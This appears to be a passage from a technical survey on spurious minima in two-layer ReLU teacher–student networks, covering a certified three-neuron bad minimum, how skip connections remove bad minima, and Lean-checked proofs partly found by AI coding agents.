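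In experiments with Gaussian inputs and labels from a 10-neuron teacher, the fraction of regions with a global minimum approached one only when the width exceeded the number of possible patterns. This fraction weights small and large regions equally, although random initial weights land in large regions more often. Sampling regions with Gaussian weights gave similar results, though somewhat smaller widths were enough on some data.

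For orthogonal inputs, Boursier and colleagues prove that the large width is necessary for training too. With such inputs, the set of inputs that activate a neuron never changes during gradient flow, so the activation patterns the global minimum requires must be present at initialization. With 60 orthogonal inputs, no zero labels and a small enough λ, a student with a million neurons fails to reach the global minimum with probability above 99.9%. The student can still fit the data almost perfectly but uses larger weights than necessary, so this failure is milder than a reversed neuron.

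The scale of the initial weights also matters. Neurons that start very small tend to align with a few directions before they grow, and Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that even infinitely wide ReLU students can then end at bad minima without weight decay. For training with weight decay, they construct data sets of d inputs in d dimensions, for any d ≥ 3, labelled by a single teacher neuron. If the initial weights and λ are small enough, a student of any width m has probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m of ending as a network equivalent to one neuron close to the teacher. A student with neurons in two directions would have a lower regularised loss, so on these data the network at the global minimum does not compute the teacher's function, although the one at the spurious stationary point nearly does.

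## ReLU minima that persist at every width

When the teacher is orthonormal, adding one or two extra neurons to a ReLU student removes almost all bad minima. However, in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo, Balakin and Loho (2026) construct a teacher with three neurons and two inputs for which a bad minimum exists at every student width of three or more. They also prove that a trainable linear connection from the input to the output removes this minimum, and does the same for a class of teachers.

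### Three neurons pointing the wrong way

The inputs are Gaussian with d = 2, and the neurons have no biases. The teacher's weight vectors have length one and point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The output weights may also be trained. Rescaling a neuron can make any positive output weight a equal to one, so "length" below means the length of aw.

The neurons of the stuck student point at about 320, 190 and 65 degrees and have lengths 1.000, 1.391 and 0.604. The directions opposite the teacher neurons are 330, 180 and 60 degrees, and each student neuron lies within 11 degrees of one of them. This minimum therefore involves reversed neurons, like those for orthonormal teachers.

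Reversing a ReLU neuron's weight vector v changes its output by the linear function v·x, so a student that reversed all three teacher vectors exactly would be wrong by (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)·x. The three vectors nearly cancel, so the loss would be only 0.134, compared with 0.971 for a student that always outputs zero. Tilting the neurons by 5 to 10 degrees and changing their lengths corrects most of this error and lowers the loss to 0.0042, where every small change raises it.

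### Certifying the minimum

Like Safran and Shamir, Zimmermann and colleagues start from a numerical candidate and prove that a true minimum lies next to it. They describe the student by three lengths and three angles, and let each of these six numbers vary by up to r = 1/50,000 around the candidate. For the loss multiplied by 2π, they prove two bounds:

- The curvature is at least λ = 1/16 in every direction, everywhere in this box.
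- The gradient at the centre has length g below 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Since 2g is about 2,000 times smaller than λr, the loss is higher everywhere on the boundary of the box than at its centre, so the box contains a minimum. This minimum is unique in the box because the loss is strictly convex there. The proof needs no bound on the third derivative because the curvature bound covers the whole box.

To bound the curvature, Zimmermann and colleagues write the Hessian as CᵀC + I/10 plus an error, where C is a fixed matrix of rational numbers. CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of CᵀC + I/10 is at least 0.1. Each entry of the error is at most 1/250 in absolute value throughout the box, so the error can lower an eigenvalue by at most 6/250 = 0.024. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian is therefore at least 0.076 throughout the box.

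The loss is positive for every student in the box because no such student can equal the teacher. On inputs of the form (ξ, 1), the teacher neuron at 0 degrees outputs max(ξ, 0), which has a kink at ξ = 0. All other teacher neurons, and all neurons of any student in the box, are smooth there.

### Why extra neurons do not help

Replacing the neuron at 65 degrees with several neurons in the same direction, whose lengths add up to 0.604, widens the student without changing its function or loss. A student with 100 neurons then has 98 of length 0.006 in that direction. The minimum persists only if these copies cannot lower the loss by moving apart.

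For two halves of a neuron, the answer depends on the sign of the student sum Σ_{j≠i} |w_j| sin θ_ij minus the teacher sum Σ_r sin φ_ir, a difference that appeared earlier in the trace of B_i. With two inputs, a neuron can move perpendicular to its weight vector along only one line, so this sign alone determines the answer.

| Neuron at | Student sum | Teacher sum | Loss when the two halves move apart |
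|---|---|---|---|
| 320° | 1.65 | 1.80 | falls |
| 190° | 1.27 | 1.58 | falls |
| 65° | 2.11 | 2.00 | rises |

Splitting the neuron at 320 or 190 degrees gives a saddle, but splitting the one at 65 degrees doesn't. A full proof must also allow all the neurons to move at once. Let R(θ) be the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small neuron pointing at θ. At a stationary point, R and its slope are zero in the direction of every student neuron. At 65 degrees R also curves upward, which Zimmermann and colleagues call positive residual curvature, so adding a small neuron slightly to either side increases the loss.

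Any student close to the widened one can be reduced to three neurons by merging its copies into one neuron with their total length and their average direction, weighted by length. Merging cannot raise the loss, because R is convex near 65 degrees. The merged student lies close to the original minimum, so its loss is at least 0.0042, and the wider student's loss is at least as high.

From width four up, the minimum is flat, because length can move from one copy of a neuron to another without changing the loss. One copy can therefore shrink to zero while another takes over its length. The first can then grow again, as any spare neuron at zero can, and lower the loss at an initial rate of at least 0.0028 per unit of length. Gradient descent does not find this path out of the minimum, because the gradient is zero along the flat part. The theorem gives no estimate of how often training from random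 weights ends at this minimum.

This does not contradict the splitting theorem of Safran and colleagues. The theorem assumes an orthonormal teacher, which three vectors in a plane cannot form, and it guarantees only that some neuron gives a saddle when split. Here the three neurons' lengths add up to 2.996, just under the theorem's limit of 3, and two of the neurons give a saddle when split. The third does not, which breaks the stronger pattern in their experiments, where splitting any neuron gave a saddle. The minima that disappear in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* also belong to particular symmetric families, for teachers that are orthonormal or close to it.

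Bad minima persist under widening more easily when the training sample is finite. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) proves that a local minimum remains one when the added ReLU neurons are inactive on every training input. With Gaussian inputs, every non-zero neuron is active on some inputs, so the extra neurons above have to be copies. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2024) shows that, for the empirical loss of networks with one output, a stationary point is a local minimum exactly when it has no "escape neuron", a type of neuron defined by a first-order condition.

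### What a linear connection changes

Now give the student a linear skip connection, so that it outputs

b·x + σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(w_m·x)

with a trainable vector b. The teacher may have such a term too, with a fixed vector b* that can be zero. The identity max(z, 0) = |z|/2 + z/2 turns the student's output into

(b + ½ Σ_j w_j)·x + ½ Σ_j |w_j·x|,

and it splits the teacher's output in the same way. The linear part changes sign when x becomes −x, whereas the absolute values do not change. Over Gaussian inputs, the product of the two parts therefore averages to zero, and the loss is a sum of two separate terms:

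L = L_abs + ½|b − b̂|², with b̂ = b* + ½(Σ_r v_r − Σ_j w_j),

where L_abs is the loss of a student with activation |z|/2 learning from a teacher with the same activation.

Without skip connections, the second term is |Σ_j w_j − Σ_r v_r|²/8. At the three-neuron bad minimum, it contributes about 0.0001 to the loss, and L_abs contributes 0.0041. The student gets the linear part nearly right by tilting its neurons, which makes the absolute-value part worse. With a skip connection, b alone can correct the linear part, so a student whose neurons are exactly reversed reaches zero loss with b = v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

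A student with a skip connection is at a local minimum exactly when b = b̂ and its neurons are at a local minimum of L_abs, so only networks of absolute values need study. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) had already used this reduction in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*. For students at least as wide as the teacher, with non-negative output weights, they prove that the gradient's norm is at least a constant times the loss once the loss is below a threshold. This is weaker than the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which fails for ReLU students with surplus neurons, but it rules out spurious stationary points below the threshold. Bad minima above the threshold remain possible. Gradient descent that starts below the threshold reaches loss ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. The threshold does not depend on the student's width, but it shrinks as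 the angles between the teacher's neurons get smaller.

The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues has no such threshold and allows any angles between the teacher's neurons. It assumes that the teacher's output weights are positive, that its weight vectors lie in a plane (the input dimension can be larger), and that the student is at least as wide as the teacher. Under these assumptions, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. If the output weights are fixed at one, there are no bad local minima. The theorem does not cover minima with negative output weights or establish that all saddles are strict.

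The same identity helps in a classification problem. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest weights with which a ReLU network with one input separates two classes by a fixed margin. For data with at least three label switches and a mild condition on where zero lies among the inputs, they prove that adding an unpenalised skip connection with a constant term makes every KKT point (the counterpart of a stationary point under constraints) globally optimal. Without that connection, for the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, the minimum of half the sum of squared weights is 6, but there are also KKT points with values 7 and 11.

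### Reducing the problem to a plane

The proof first shows that, at a local minimum with non-negative output weights, every active student neuron lies in the span of the teacher's vectors. This holds in any dimension above one, with or without a skip connection, and even for teachers with negative output weights. The result is consistent with the two-neuron problem, where the only stationary points outside the teacher plane were saddles.

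To prove it, Zimmermann and colleagues stretch the parts of the student vectors that lie outside the span. The curvature of the loss along this stretch, plus its curvatures along certain movements inside the span, equals a multiple of the slope along the stretch. At a local minimum the slope is zero and no curvature is negative, so the curvature along the stretch is zero. The mixed second derivative of the loss along the stretch and any other movement must then be zero too. But for the movement that scales all student vectors together, this mixed derivative is half the rate at which the student's mean squared output grows during the stretch. That rate is positive if any student vector has a part outside the span, so at a local minimum they all lie inside it.

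A neuron with zero output weight can't create a bad minimum of L_abs either. Its output weight can become slightly positive or negative, and its direction can shift slightly. If none of these changes lowers the loss, R is zero over a range of directions, which implies that R is zero everywhere and the student fits the teacher. In the plane, this implication requires a teacher without negative output weights. Zimmermann and colleagues give a counterexample with five teacher neurons at 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees and output weights 1, −2√3, 5, −2√3 and 1. This teacher's output is uncorrelated with that of any neuron pointing within 30 degrees of the first axis, so a single student neuron in that range with zero output weight is at a bad minimum.

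### Student and teacher lines must alternate

What remains is a student in the plane with positive output weights. Since |w·x| is the same for w and −w, each neuron now counts only as a line through the origin. Let R(θ) be the rate at which L_abs changes when one adds a small neuron along the line at angle θ. Between the lines of the student and the teacher, R satisfies

R⁗ + 2R″ + R = 0.

The same equation describes a thin elastic ring bent by point forces, where student lines push one way and teacher lines the other. At a stationary point, R and its slope are zero at every student line, as if the ring were clamped there. The ring's shape between two neighbouring student lines then depends only on the teacher lines between them. If there are any, R is negative throughout the gap and curves downward at both ends. Otherwise, R is zero throughout the gap.

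Neighbouring gaps share a student line, and the curvature is continuous across it, so either every gap contains a teacher line or none does. The second case is impossible, because without opposing forces R would be positive everywhere. (Where a student line and a teacher line coincide, only the difference in their lengths counts. Zimmermann and colleagues treat students with at most one line of positive net length separately.)

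Since R curves downward at every student line, two student neurons on the same line can lower the loss by moving apart, unlike the copies at 65 degrees in the student without a skip connection. At a bad minimum, the m student lines must therefore be distinct, with a teacher line in each of the m gaps between them, so m cannot exceed m*. This proves that students wider than the teacher have no bad minima.

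At matched width, one case is left, in which student and teacher lines alternate around the half-circle. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a direction of negative curvature for this case, along which all student lines turn the same way, at speeds that depend on the neighbouring gaps, while their lengths adjust. For example, when the teacher lines are at 0 and 90 degrees, student lines of length 0.982 at 45 and 135 degrees form a stationary point with L_abs = 0.0145. Turning both student lines by a small angle φ (in radians) lowers the loss by 0.047φ², and a turn of 45 degrees aligns them with the teacher.

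Without a skip connection, student neurons can share directions. With two inputs and positive student output weights, every stationary point has at most 2m* distinct student directions, so a student with 1,000 neurons learning from a teacher with three has at most six. Some student reaches this bound for every odd m* ≥ 3. For example, the teacher vectors can have length 2 and point to the corners of a regular polygon, while the student vectors have length 1 and point to the corners and their opposites. Since 2σ(z) = σ(z) + σ(−z) + z and the corners add up to zero, this student fits the teacher perfectly, although half of its neurons point in directions that no teacher neuron has.

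### Finite samples and teachers outside a plane

The theorem concerns the population loss. Its finite-sample version covers only students that have non-negative output weights and the lowest empirical loss of all students within a fixed distance r. Such a student has zero empirical loss if the labels come from the teacher without noise and the inputs resemble a Gaussian sample closely enough for that r. Large samples from any rotationally symmetric distribution with finite, non-zero variance meet the condition on the inputs with high probability. The proof is by contradiction and doesn't give a sample size. It is not known whether there are bad minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance.

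Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the population theorem also holds for teachers whose vectors do not lie in a plane. The results on the teacher's span and on neurons with zero output weight already hold in higher dimensions, but the alternation argument relies on the order of lines around a half-circle, and the researchers know of no replacement for it. If the conjecture is true, a skip connection would also remove the bad minima with reversed neurons that trap students of orthonormal teachers.

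### Proofs found by AI and checked in Lean

Language models, working through the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, found much of this mathematics between July and September 2026. An agent found the comparison with an elastic ring while searching the literature for the equation. At first, other model instances checked the proofs, but they missed errors, so the team moved to the proof assistant Lean and accepted only complete proofs that used no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. The numerical steps for the three-neuron minimum use exact rational arithmetic.

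Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement means what the paper claims. Lean, for example, assigns the value zero to integrals that do not converge, so a careless definition of the loss could make a theorem about zero loss trivially true. The development therefore includes separate proofs that the integrals converge.

The inequality that completes the matched-width case has a full proof only in Lean. Zimmermann and colleagues tried repeatedly to turn that proof into a readable one and gave up. They rewrote the main ideas of the other arguments largely by hand, then had an agent build the final Lean proofs to follow those rewrites.
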